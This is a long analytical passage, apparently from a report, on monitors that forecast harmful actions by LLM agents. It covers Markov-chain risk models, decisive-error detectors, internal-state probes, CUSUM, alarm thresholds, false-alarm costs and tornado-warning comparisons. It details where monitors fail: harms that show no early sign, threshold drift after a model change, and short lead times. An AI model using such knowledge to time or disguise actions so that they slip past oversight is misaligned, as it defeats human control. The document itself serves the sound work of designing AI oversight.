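*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reduces everything an agent has done to three facts: the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules turn these facts into a risk level, from "safe" to "violated". It then counts how often agents in past runs moved from one level to another in a single step. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

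The example below uses their counts. It merges the two highest levels short of a violation into "high", because each leads to a violation on 7% of steps.

| Risk now | Mild next | High next | Violation next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| High | – | 93% | 7% |

Let M(h) be the chance of a violation within h steps for an agent now at mild risk, and H(h) the same chance at high risk. Then

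H(h) = 1 − 0.93ʰ

M(h) = 0.13 + 0.74 × M(h−1) + 0.13 × H(h−1)

The second formula adds the probability of an immediate violation to the probabilities that the agent stays at mild risk or moves to high risk and then commits a violation within the remaining h−1 steps. For one step, M is 13%. For two steps it is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%, and for five steps it is 45%. A monitor that raises an alarm when the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 40% would warn as soon as the agent reaches mild risk. In 55% of those cases, no violation would follow within five steps.

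An agent at high risk has only a 30% chance of a violation within five steps, lower than at mild risk. The pooled counts mix different kinds of task, and mild risk occurs mostly in the kinds where violations are common. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fit a separate chain for each kind. In research and communication tasks, an agent at mild risk has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stays below 5% at every risk level.

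The monitor was tested on 72 held-out runs from a set of 357 by Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. It caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). An AI judge that looked at each step separately caught only 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs.

These results give little evidence that following the agent's behaviour helps, because the kind of task alone almost fully predicts whether a run contains a violation. Across the 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the safe runs.

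The labels also make violations easy to predict because they depend on which tools the agent used. An agent that reads customer records and then emails a summary can be labeled a violator even if it removed every personal detail.

### ProbGuard: warnings measured in seconds

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses a Markov chain, but builds its states from true-or-false facts chosen for each setting, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. The researchers tested it in simulation on a household agent and on self-driving software with no language model, and learned each chain from only 30 runs.

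The driving test is unusual in reporting lead time in seconds. The table gives the average warning times in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation.

| Alarm when the chance of staying safe falls below | Shortest warning | Median | Longest | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 23.0 seconds | 75% |
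| 70% | 0.8 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 38.7 seconds | 100% |

The 38.7-second warning is not evidence that the monitor can predict harm, because at that setting it also flagged every safe run. At the setting with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the harm.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agent safety methods, describes the 15.8-second warning as meaningful time for a human supervisor. This is reasonable for a safety driver already watching the road, but not for an on-call engineer, who typically needs four to five minutes just to send a first message.

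*DreamGuard* (2026) also forecasts risk over several time horizons before each action. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. That figure includes warnings one step ahead and warnings 20 steps ahead without distinguishing them, so a designer cannot work out lead time from it.

### AgentForesight: finding the error that ruins the run

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction could have turned a failed run into a successful one. They used pairs of records that differ by a single step, training the monitor to let the run continue when the record ends just before the error and to raise an alarm when the record includes it.

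The data consist of 2,272 runs in which teams of agents worked on mathematics, coding and research tasks, and 1,114 of these runs failed. In many of the failed runs, the researchers had inserted the error, so they knew where it was. In the other failed runs, several AI judges located it.

On test runs, the monitor identified the exact step where the labelled error occurred in 59.5% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.4% of successful runs. When it flagged a failed run, the step it identified was on average 0.59 steps from the labelled error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, was almost as accurate on failures (54.0%) but raised false alarms on 43.2% of successful runs. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 57.7% and an average distance of 1.62 steps on a separate collection of failed runs.

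The monitor detects the faulty step only after the agent has taken it, so it does not predict the error. Its lead time is the time between the error and the point at which correction no longer helps. In the failed coding runs described earlier, the median gap was 19 steps, or about a minute and a half at the median pace. The test covered task failures, such as wrong answers in mathematics, few of which would have harmed anyone.

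*CURA* (2026) reports much earlier warnings for agents that operate a computer. Its monitor flagged only 42.3% of failed runs, at a median of 31 steps before the run ended, with false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. If the agent takes 48 seconds a step, like the screen-operating agent mentioned earlier, 31 steps would last about 25 minutes, long enough for a person to review the alarm. But the warning time is measured to the end of the run, which may come well after the last step at which the failure could have been prevented.

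Evidence from the planning stage, before the agent acted, separated failures from successes with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Latent reachability: reading the model's internal state

A monitor may gain time by examining the model's internal computation instead of waiting for its output. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies a method from control engineering to the internal numbers that a language model computes as it writes each token. Engineers use the method to work out which states will lead an aircraft or a robot into an unsafe one.

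A small neural network reads these numbers and estimates

V(t) = the lowest value of (0.5 − p) from token t to the end of the text

where p is the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the text so far is offensive. If V(t) is zero or below, the model is heading for text that the classifier would judge offensive, and the monitor raises an alarm.

The researchers tested five open models. On Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98.5% of offensive texts and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. A simpler version, which learned only from how each text ended, caught 96.0% and wrongly flagged 16%, but it raised its first alarm about three tokens later.

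Karnik and Bansal report an average lead of 7 to 10 tokens. Their table of detection times is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it shows how far into the text the first alarm came, not how far ahead of the offensive words. At 50 tokens a second, a ten-token lead lasts 0.2 seconds. That helps a chatbot, which can change course before the user reads an insult. For an agent, the lead has almost no advantage over checking the finished command before it runs. Reading internal states might reveal a harmful plan many steps ahead, but this experiment tested offensive text, not agents' actions.

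### Measured leads in seconds and minutes

The table converts steps into time at five seconds each, the median pace in *TraceLab*.

| Monitor | Measured lead | Approximate time | Lead measured up to | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 4B version | 0 or 1 step in 59% of harmful runs, more in 20% | 0 to 5 seconds in most cases | Last preventable step | 20% of safe runs |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | 3.7 steps on average | Under 20 seconds | Labelled violation | 12% of safe runs |
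| Wang, Wei and colleagues, driving | 6.2 seconds at the median | 6.2 seconds | Collision or traffic violation | None at this setting |
| Zhang and colleagues | None before the error | Depends on what follows the error | Decisive error | 2.4% of successful runs |
| *CURA* | 31 steps at the median, for the 42% of failures it flagged | 2.6 minutes, or 25 minutes for a slow agent | End of the run | 6.6% of successful runs |
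| Karnik and Bansal | 7 to 10 tokens | Under a second | Offensive text | 25% of other texts (Llama2-7b) |

The time per step matters as much as the number of steps. At the mean pace of 28 seconds per step, 3.7 steps last nearly two minutes. But a designer cannot count on having that much time, because the steps just before a harmful command may well be quicker.

### Is an alarm two steps ahead too early?

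Gu and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes two or more steps before the last preventable step, and they consider early alarms a defect. They illustrate the problem with 512 pairs of runs that AI models wrote for training. The two runs in each pair are identical until one breaks the policy and the other follows it, for instance by sending the same file to an approved recipient. Any alarm on the shared steps would also stop the harmless run.

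The argument is sound for these pairs, since nothing in the record distinguishes the two runs before they diverge. But the pairs contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs by design. In real use, the same beginning might lead to harm half the time or once in 10,000 runs. Monitors like SafetyDrift and ProbGuard are designed to estimate this frequency, and a high enough chance of harm can justify an alarm before the agent has done anything wrong.

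How early an alarm should come depends on what it triggers. If it automatically blocks the action, two steps' notice has no benefit, because blocking the last preventable step works just as well and interrupts less harmless work. If it only notifies a person while the agent continues, an alarm at the last preventable step leaves no time to respond, and two steps' notice would hardly help. During a ten-minute review, a coding agent takes about 120 steps at the median pace and 21 at the mean pace. Because people need this much time, it makes more sense to pause the agent than to require slightly earlier alarms.

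Early alarms are still useful when a monitor cannot hold the action, such as a script that is already running, or when the response causes little disruption. For example, StepSafe's training gives full marks for a question asked at the first sign of harm, however far off the harm is. In the household test by Wang, Wei and colleagues, the response to an alarm greatly affected both safety and task completion. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent at each alarm cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but also cut completed tasks to 10.4%. When the same alarms only warned the agent and let it replan, 14.1% of runs became unsafe and it completed 47.7% of its tasks.

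An alarm can also trigger a stronger monitor. In *CURA*, alarms triggered a more capable model on 38 runs, which prevented 23 of the 70 failures that would otherwise have occurred.

Good predictions don't guarantee that acting on them will help. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, compared real monitors with random alarms raised equally often. The real monitors did better in only 5 of 15 comparisons. A decoy that inverted one monitor's signal also beat random alarms in all four test settings. StepSafe's main results don't show whether acting on predictions helps, because they come from recorded runs in which the agent cannot react. A live agent might find another way to do the harm after a block, or fail at a harmless task after an unnecessary question.

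Whether an alarm counts as early or false can also depend on how the monitor is scored. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for detecting misalignment during training. The monitor's median lead was zero training steps, and its mean lead was 0.4. It raised five false alarms, a rate of 2.0%, but all five came in training runs that later crossed the danger threshold, so someone who could use the extra notice would have counted them as early warnings.

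### Harms that show no early sign

A monitor cannot predict harm in a run where the harmful action is the first sign of danger. Gu and colleagues' timing figures include such runs only if the agent took some other action first, even an innocent one. The figures therefore don't measure how well a monitor would do against an agent that deletes a database with its first command.

SafetyDrift's rules leave out another kind of harm, because a run can count as a violation only if the agent has read sensitive data and used the network. A local script that wipes a folder of family photos might never count, so the monitor would not learn to predict it. Its chains for system administration and debugging also put the risk below 5% at every level, although agents often delete data in that kind of work.

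A designer can label the first sign of harm in a sample of harmful runs and count the runs in which it appears only at the last step where the harm could still be prevented. If a quarter of the runs are like this, a monitor that relies on prediction alone can detect at most 75% of harmful runs in time, however good its forecasts are.

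## How to set the alarm threshold

Most monitors score each step or run and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The best setting depends on the downsides of an intervention, how much harm it prevents and how quickly it takes effect. In the example below, a team that needs 20 minutes to respond has to accept about 10,000 false alarms a month to prevent any harm. An automatic pause can prevent almost as much harm with a tenth of the false alarms.

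### When acting on an alarm pays

Let p be the chance that a run will do harm, given the alarm. L is the loss if it does, C is the cost of intervening, and q is the chance that the intervention comes in time and works. If nobody intervenes, the expected loss is p × L. Intervening costs C whatever happens, and the harm still gets through with probability p × (1 − q), so the expected total is C + p × (1 − q) × L. Intervening is cheaper when

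p × q × L > C

Suppose losing a customer database would cost $100,000, and a pause with a short review costs $20 and prevents the loss 90% of the time. Pausing is worth the cost once the chance of loss exceeds 20 / (0.9 × 100,000), or about 1 in 4,500, even though almost every alarm at that level is false.

Weather forecasters use a version of this rule without q. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who drop their work for an hour lose $60, and a wolf would take sheep worth $600, so the boy should call them once the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. If the villagers had only a 50% chance of arriving in time, the threshold would be 20%. If they had a 10% chance, calling them would break even only if the boy were certain there was a wolf.

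The threshold C / (q × L) rises as q falls. Once q is below C / L, the threshold exceeds 1, so no alarm is worth acting on, however accurate the monitor. This happens when an alarm leaves less time than the response needs. Such an alarm may still be worth acting on to limit further damage, but L then includes only the loss that the response can still prevent.

Response times vary, so q is usually between zero and one. In the earlier queue with 5 alarms an hour, only 34% of reviews finish within 25 minutes, so q is at most 0.34 for an alarm with 25 minutes of lead time. The chance of harm then has to be about three times as high as with an instant response to justify acting.

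C should also include any damage the intervention itself does. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) gives an example in which an agent would complete half its tasks without a monitor. The monitor flags 90% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed, and each alarm restarts the agent from scratch. With the same 90% accuracy, the monitor raises the overall success rate by 35 percentage points if restarted runs succeed 80% of the time, but lowers it by five points if they never succeed.

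*RESCUE* calculates how many false alarms a robot's monitor can raise before they outweigh its benefit, when the only response is to stop and start again. In these tests, a failing robot kept trying until its time ran out, so an alarm saved only the remaining time, and a later alarm saved less. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. An agent about to erase a database could do far more damage, but such runs are also far rarer than failed robot tasks.

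### A million runs a month

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a month, 10 of which would do harm. The company can choose between two settings for its monitor. If a person responds to the alarm, it takes 20 minutes to stop the agent, including 10 minutes of review. An automatic pause stops the agent almost immediately, and the agent stays paused while a person reviews the alarm.

| | Early setting | Late setting |
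|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Harmful runs caught | 9 | 8 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| Review time per month | 1,668 hours | 168 hours |
| Harms prevented by a human response | 9 | 0 |
| Harms prevented with an automatic pause | 9 | 8 |

The early setting raises a false alarm on only 1% of harmless runs, but harmful runs are so rare that fewer than one alarm in 1,100 is true. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that this rarity makes the false alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. Catching the one harmful run in ten that the monitor misses would barely change the share of true alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could raise only about nine false alarms per million runs.

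Without an automatic pause, reviewers would spend 168 hours a month on the late setting's alarms and prevent no harms. The early setting prevents nine harms and takes about 185 hours of review for each one. It raises 14 alarms an hour and each reviewer can clear six in that time, so at least three reviewers have to be on duty at any hour, which takes about 13 people working 40 hours a week.

The right comparison between two settings is between the extra alarms and the extra harm they prevent. With the pause, the late setting prevents eight harms at 21 hours of review each. Moving to the early setting would prevent one more harm and add 1,500 hours of review. If an hour costs $100, preventing the ninth harm costs $150,000 and delays 9,000 more harmless runs. If each harm cost $50,000, a manager who looked only at the early setting's average, about $18,500 per harm prevented, would choose that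 setting and lose money on the change.

A month of data is also too little to distinguish the one-catch difference from chance. A monitor that caught 8 of 10 harmful runs could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The company would need many more harmful runs, most of them simulated, to know whether the early setting catches more.

The table counts false alarms per run, but many monitors check every step, and their false alarms add up over a run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that a 5% false alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. To match the late setting's rate of 0.1% per run, a monitor that checks 100 steps would need a false alarm rate of about 0.001% per step.

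### Adding up evidence over many steps

A monitor can lower its false alarm rate by waiting for more evidence. Sequential detection adds up weak signs until the total crosses a line. The best-known procedure is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page developed for quality control in 1954. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give it as a simple rule. After each step, the monitor calculates

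s = ln(probability of this step in a harmful run / probability of this step in a harmless run)

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + s)

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen line.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 3. Opening a password file is four times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one, so it adds 1.39 to the running total. Running the project's tests is half as likely, so it subtracts 0.69. If an agent opens a password file, runs the tests and then opens two more password files, the totals are 1.39, 0.69, 2.08 and 3.47, and the alarm goes off at the fourth step. The total never falls below zero because otherwise 500 harmless steps could push it so low that later harmful behavior would take a long time to raise it to the threshold.

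Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is close to the best possible procedure when false alarms are rare. He judged each procedure by its average delay in detecting a change that comes at the worst moment, after the most misleading steps. Later work proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure.

Lorden's result gives a useful approximation:

detection delay in steps ≈ ln(average steps between false alarms) / information per step

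The information per step is the average value of s after the agent's behaviour has changed. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that the monitor has to collect a fixed amount of evidence to keep false alarms a given distance apart, and that each step supplies part of it.

| Information per step | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 steps | Delay at one per 100,000 steps | Extra delay |
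|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 345 steps | 576 steps | 230 steps |
| 0.1 | 69 steps | 115 steps | 46 steps |
| 0.5 | 14 steps | 23 steps | 9 steps |
| 3.5 | 2 steps | 3 steps | 1 step |

At 0.1 units per step, cutting false alarms a hundredfold adds about 46 steps of delay. For a coding agent, that is under four minutes at the median pace in *TraceLab* and about 21 minutes at the mean pace. The added delay is much smaller when each step is more informative. The last row uses the estimate in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* for detecting when a model starts inventing text, with each token as one observation. Giving the monitor better evidence, such as the agent's reasoning or the results of its tool calls, therefore shortens the delay at every false alarm rate.

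The formula also provides a check on the company's two settings. If its runs average 100 steps, the early setting gives one false alarm per 10,000 steps and the late setting one per 100,000. If evidence grows by 0.1 units per step, this tenfold reduction should delay alarms by about 23 steps, or 11 minutes at the mean pace. The late setting's alarms actually come 55 minutes later, which implies that evidence grows by only about 0.02 units per step at that pace. With stronger evidence per step, a monitor would lose much less warning by using the late setting.

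The simplest version of the theory makes strong assumptions: the steps are independent, the agent's behaviour changes once and stays changed, and the designer knows what harmful and harmless runs look like. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) relaxes the last assumption by designing the test for the harmful and harmless possibilities that are hardest to tell apart. This test generally detects the change more slowly than one designed for the correct possibilities.

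Agents may also do harm before enough evidence has built up. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a CUSUM monitor on the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues had collected. The monitor detected none of the 61% that ended within three steps of the error. Among the 7% that continued for at least nine steps after the error, it detected 51%, compared with 17% for a monitor that judged each step separately.

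A single threshold can raise an alarm sooner than a more elaborate test. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared simple monitors, which alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed value, with sequential tests that use the same scores. The simple monitors alarmed earlier on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. On mathematical reasoning, the sequential tests detected more of the wrong answers, but much later. A designer with a short warning window may prefer a single threshold for the most obvious signs and keep CUSUM for slow harms such as intrusions.

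### Matching the response to the evidence

According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, when intruders are rare, acting on every signal is too expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. One way to avoid both problems is a graded response, in which weak evidence triggers a minor intervention and only strong evidence triggers a full stop.

The decision rule gives a threshold for each level. A stronger response is worth its extra cost when

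p > extra cost / (extra chance of preventing the harm × L)

The table applies this to a harm of $100,000. The costs and success rates are assumptions, and each threshold comes from comparing a response with the one in the row above.

| Response | Cost | Chance of preventing the harm | Worth using when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the run and send it to a stronger monitor | $0.50 | 30% | 0.002% |
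| Pause the agent for human review | $20 | 90% | 0.03% |
| Stop the agent and revoke its credentials | $2,000 | 99% | 22% |

These levels let the company with a million runs use both settings. About 0.8% of the late setting's alarms are true, so each one justifies a pause. Of the alarms that only the early setting raises, about one in 9,000 (0.011%) is true, which justifies using a stronger monitor but not a person's time. A suspicious run would therefore get the stronger monitor an hour before the harm and a pause five minutes before it. Neither alarm justifies a full stop by itself, but p can easily rise above 22% if a reviewer finds clear signs of an attack.

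*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured this trade-off in an experiment where one AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, scored the second agent before each of its outputs. At a lenient threshold, the probe caught 82% of the outputs that leaked the secret, but it also flagged 5.5% of the outputs in runs where the agent refused throughout. That false alarm rate is acceptable if each flag only triggers a check, but halting the agent at every flag would have stopped 59% of these harmless runs.

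With a threshold strict enough to halt only about one harmless run in twenty, the probe caught 26% of the leaking runs. Raghav therefore recommends a lenient threshold for escalating a call and a strict one for halting the agent. The second check needs information that the first did not use, such as the drafted reply. Requiring a text monitor to agree using the same input did not help. The best combination caught 9 of the 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10.

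Some evidence should never trigger more than the least disruptive response. In one example in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), the monitor's score had crossed the threshold when the user made the request, before the agent had done anything. The same kind of request also appears in runs where the agent refuses. Halting the agent because of the request would stop it even when it might have refused, while watching the rest of the run more closely disrupts little.

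The threshold for pausing an agent should be higher when a pause costs more, and that cost depends on what the agent is doing. A pause that costs $20 for an overnight coding job could cost thousands for an agent that is serving customers.

### When the loss and the chance of harm are uncertain

Designers rarely know p or L to within a factor of ten, but they often don't need to. If a pause costs $20 and works 90% of the time, pausing is worthwhile whenever p × L exceeds about $22. Suppose p lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and L between $500,000 and $5 million. Then p × L is at least $50, so better estimates would not change the decision to pause. More research is worthwhile only if the range of p × L includes the break-even point.

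The designer should set L to the average loss, not the typical one. If nine harms in ten cost $10,000 and the tenth costs $10 million, the average is about $1 million. Someone who used the typical figure would set the threshold 100 times too high.

A few past incidents are a poor basis for fine-tuning a threshold. *Optimizing policymakers’ loss functions in crisis prediction* compared ways of setting thresholds for models that warn of crises. Thresholds fixed in advance, purely from how many false alarms a policymaker would accept to avoid missing a crisis, were more stable than thresholds fitted to past data, and did as well or better on new data. A company could similarly decide to accept 1,000 false alarms to prevent one harm, which puts the threshold at a probability of about 0.1%. This only works if the monitor's probabilities are roughly right, so that about one in 1,000 of the runs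 it scores at 0.1% would do harm.

The threshold should also change with the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) treats it as the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss, and calls a system "mis-built" if nobody can adjust the threshold. The same delete command might put $100 at risk in a test environment and $1 million in production. If responding to an alarm costs the same in both, the threshold for production should be 10,000 times lower.

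Expected loss is an incomplete guide when a single harm could ruin the company. A hundred losses of $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $100 million have the same expected cost, but only the second could end the business. Stephenson, writing about weather warnings, derives the variance of the total loss as well as its average. A company with little capital has good reason to pay for the earlier setting to reduce that variance. For the very largest losses, the rule would require someone to intervene in almost every run, so the practical answer is to make the intervention cheaper, for instance by holding only the irreversible actions.

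If even rough estimates are impossible, the company can set the threshold so that alarms fill the review time it can afford. It should then work out what cost per harm that threshold implies. For example, a company that has an automatic pause and chooses the late setting is acting as if one harm costs it less than about $150,000. If its managers think that figure is far too low, they should pay for more reviewers or a better monitor.

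### When agents differ from the data behind the threshold

A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on last month's runs may give far more on next month's. Gao set thresholds for monitors that predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in its data. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20.0% of new cases. One monitor scored 0.92 for ranking runs, where 1 is perfect, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases with a harmful run.

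Changing the agents' underlying model can be worse. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents built on one open model, then used it on agents built on another, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and was hardly better than chance at telling failures from successes. It worked well again after recalibration on the new agents.

Reusing the monitor's training data causes a similar problem. When Raghav set the strict threshold on the runs that had trained the probe, the monitor halted 29% of harmless test runs instead of the intended 5%. The designer needs a separate set of safe runs. As with the stop drills, showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent safe cases. The minimum rises to 299 for a rate of 1% and about 3,000 for the late setting's 0.1%. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold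 has to be set at the highest score among them. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases.

Schirmer and colleagues use a less demanding method that keeps the false alarm rate within the budget on average. It chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

(safe runs flagged + 1) / (safe runs + 1) ≤ false alarm budget

With 99 safe runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor may flag at most four of those runs. Both guarantees hold only while new runs come from the same population as the old ones.

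Behaviour often drifts after a system goes live. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons for this, including new kinds of prompts, different users, model updates and adversaries who change tactics. It suggests applying change detection to the monitor's own scores. A simple version is to count alarms. The late setting should raise about 34 a day, and if alarms were independent, more than 50 in a day would be very rare. If that happens, someone should find out why before raising the threshold, because the extra alarms may be true.

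A monitor's false alarm rate can be much higher on one kind of task than overall. In Gao's tests, one monitor's rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging app Slack. A company with enough runs of each kind can set a separate threshold for each.

Harmless runs from a new model are easy to collect. At a million runs a month, 3,000 runs take a little over two hours, though the sample should also cover nights and weekends. If only one run in 100,000 is harmful, the designer can treat nearly all of them as safe. But that assumption fails if the update has made the agents misbehave, and a monitor recalibrated on those runs would treat the misbehaviour as normal. People should read a sample of the new runs before anyone recalibrates on them.

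The detection rate also needs to be retested, using simulated harmful runs by the new agent, and q needs to be retested as well. Jain and Vedam found that restarting a coding agent after 16 calls, instead of letting it continue to 30, raised one model's success rate by about two percentage points, but that gain depended on a single failed run. The same rule cut another model's success rate by 42 points because that model often finished its tasks after the sixteenth call.

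## What tornado warnings and hospital alerts show about early alarms

Researchers have studied the effects of early alarms for decades for tornadoes, and more recently for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In both fields, an early alarm helps only if people do something useful with the time. For tornadoes, the benefit seems to level off at about 15 minutes of warning. Places with more false alarms have had more tornado deaths, though researchers disagree about whether people there are less likely to respond to warnings.

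### How much warning people get before a tornado

The US National Weather Service (NWS) issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to a presentation by its director, Graham (2026). A warning means people in a storm's path should take shelter at once. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) compares the agency's results with its goals up to 2022.

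| Measure | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | At least 13 minutes | Not met since fiscal year 2011 |
| Average share of a tornado's track that had a warning | At least 72% | Not met since fiscal year 2011 |
| Share of warnings that no tornado followed | At most 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |

*Gaylord, Michigan Struck By Strong Tornado* (Smith, 2022) gives an average lead time of 8.4 minutes for 2012 to 2022. Smith is a critic of the agency, but the official evaluation also implies about eight minutes since 2017. Forecasters do much better with the strongest tornadoes, which are easier to recognise, and have met the 13-minute goal since 2008 for those in the top three of the six strength categories. Warnings for three such tornadoes in March 2024 came 18 minutes before touchdown on average, according to an NWS employee's email in *Severe Weather Stats for 2024 (thus far)*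 (Montgomery, 2024).

The NWS's false alarm figure is the share of warnings that were false, whereas most of the false alarm rates given earlier for AI monitors were the share of harmless runs that set off an alarm. By the NWS's measure, more than 99% of the alarms at the late setting in the million-run example were false, so a tornado warning is much more likely to be right than one of that company's alarms.

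The official lead time can also make a late warning look early. The NWS splits each tornado into one-minute segments, works out the lead time for each, and averages them. If the warning comes before the tornado forms, this gives roughly

official lead time ≈ warning before touchdown + half the time on the ground

Official lead time is averaged over the time a tornado is on the ground. If a warning comes five minutes before touchdown and the tornado lasts 20 minutes, the lead time is recorded as 15 minutes, which meets the goal, although the first people in its path had only five. In December 2022, a warning near Dallas came seven minutes after the tornado had touched down, and the official lead time was still 2.65 minutes. A developer could inflate an AI monitor's lead time in the same way by averaging over every file an agent deletes, because the files it deletes last will have the longest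 lead times.

Missed tornadoes count as zero minutes of warning, so an average of eight minutes could mean eight minutes for every tornado, or 16 minutes for half of them and nothing for the rest. If a team needs ten minutes to stop an AI agent, a monitor that always gave eight minutes' warning would prevent no harm, while one that gave 16 minutes' warning for half of incidents would prevent half the harm.

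### Does a longer warning save more lives?

In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties at different warning lead times for tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002. They used a statistical model to account for other features of each tornado, and found that warnings at some lead times cut injuries by over 40%.

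The results for deaths are harder to interpret. In Black and Ashley's (2011) summary, deaths fell as lead times rose to about 15 minutes, with the largest reduction at 10 to 15 minutes, but tornadoes with longer lead times killed more people than tornadoes with no warning. Chatwin, a student who returned to the question in 2024, calls the evidence inconclusive and says a warning no longer helps once the lead time reaches 30 minutes.

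Some people may decide after 15 minutes that the tornado warning was false and leave their shelter. Others may use the time to drive away, which is more dangerous than staying at home. In Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons says that eight of 23 people killed in tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri were in cars, but Simmons did not know whether they were trying to escape.

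The pattern could also come from the storms themselves, because the most violent tornadoes tend to get the longest warnings and also kill the most people. The statistical model adjusts for strength, but the strength categories are broad and based on damage surveyed afterwards, so some of the effect of strength may remain. Deadly tornadoes are also rare, so a handful of disasters with long warnings could change the result. The NWS's parent agency says that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, which at 1,400 tornadoes a year means about 20 deadly ones.

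Long warnings therefore probably don't cause deaths. It is more plausible that the benefit of extra warning levels off, and Simmons, in *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, also finds no further drop in casualties beyond 15 minutes of warning. Walking to a basement takes a few minutes, and someone already there gains little from another half hour.

More warning time can still help people who can use it for something else. The US National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) is developing a forecasting system that can give up to two hours' notice. According to NSSL's *2025 In a Flash* (2025), forecasters used it in March 2025 to alert first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado. The laboratory thinks the alert may have saved dozens of lives, though it gives no comparison with what would have happened without it. Two hours, unlike 15 minutes,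 is enough to staff an emergency room or move people out of mobile homes.

For AI agents, warning time beyond what the team needs to respond probably also adds little, unless the team has a slower measure ready, such as taking a fresh backup. A designer should list the possible responses and how long each takes before trying to lengthen the warning.

### Do false alarms weaken the next response?

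In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter used data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes kill more people in areas where recent warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the local share of false warnings, a typical difference between one area and another, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This effect was about as large as the effect of lead time. If forecasters issue warnings earlier but more of them are false, the additional false alarms could therefore lead to as many deaths as the extra minutes prevent.

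The study measured deaths rather than behaviour, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that matter, such as housing or how hard their storms are to forecast. Evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of warnings that were false in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter, and residents had little idea what that share was. Those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. But an earlier survey found that the actual county figures did predict how people responded, even though those residents also misperceived the figures.

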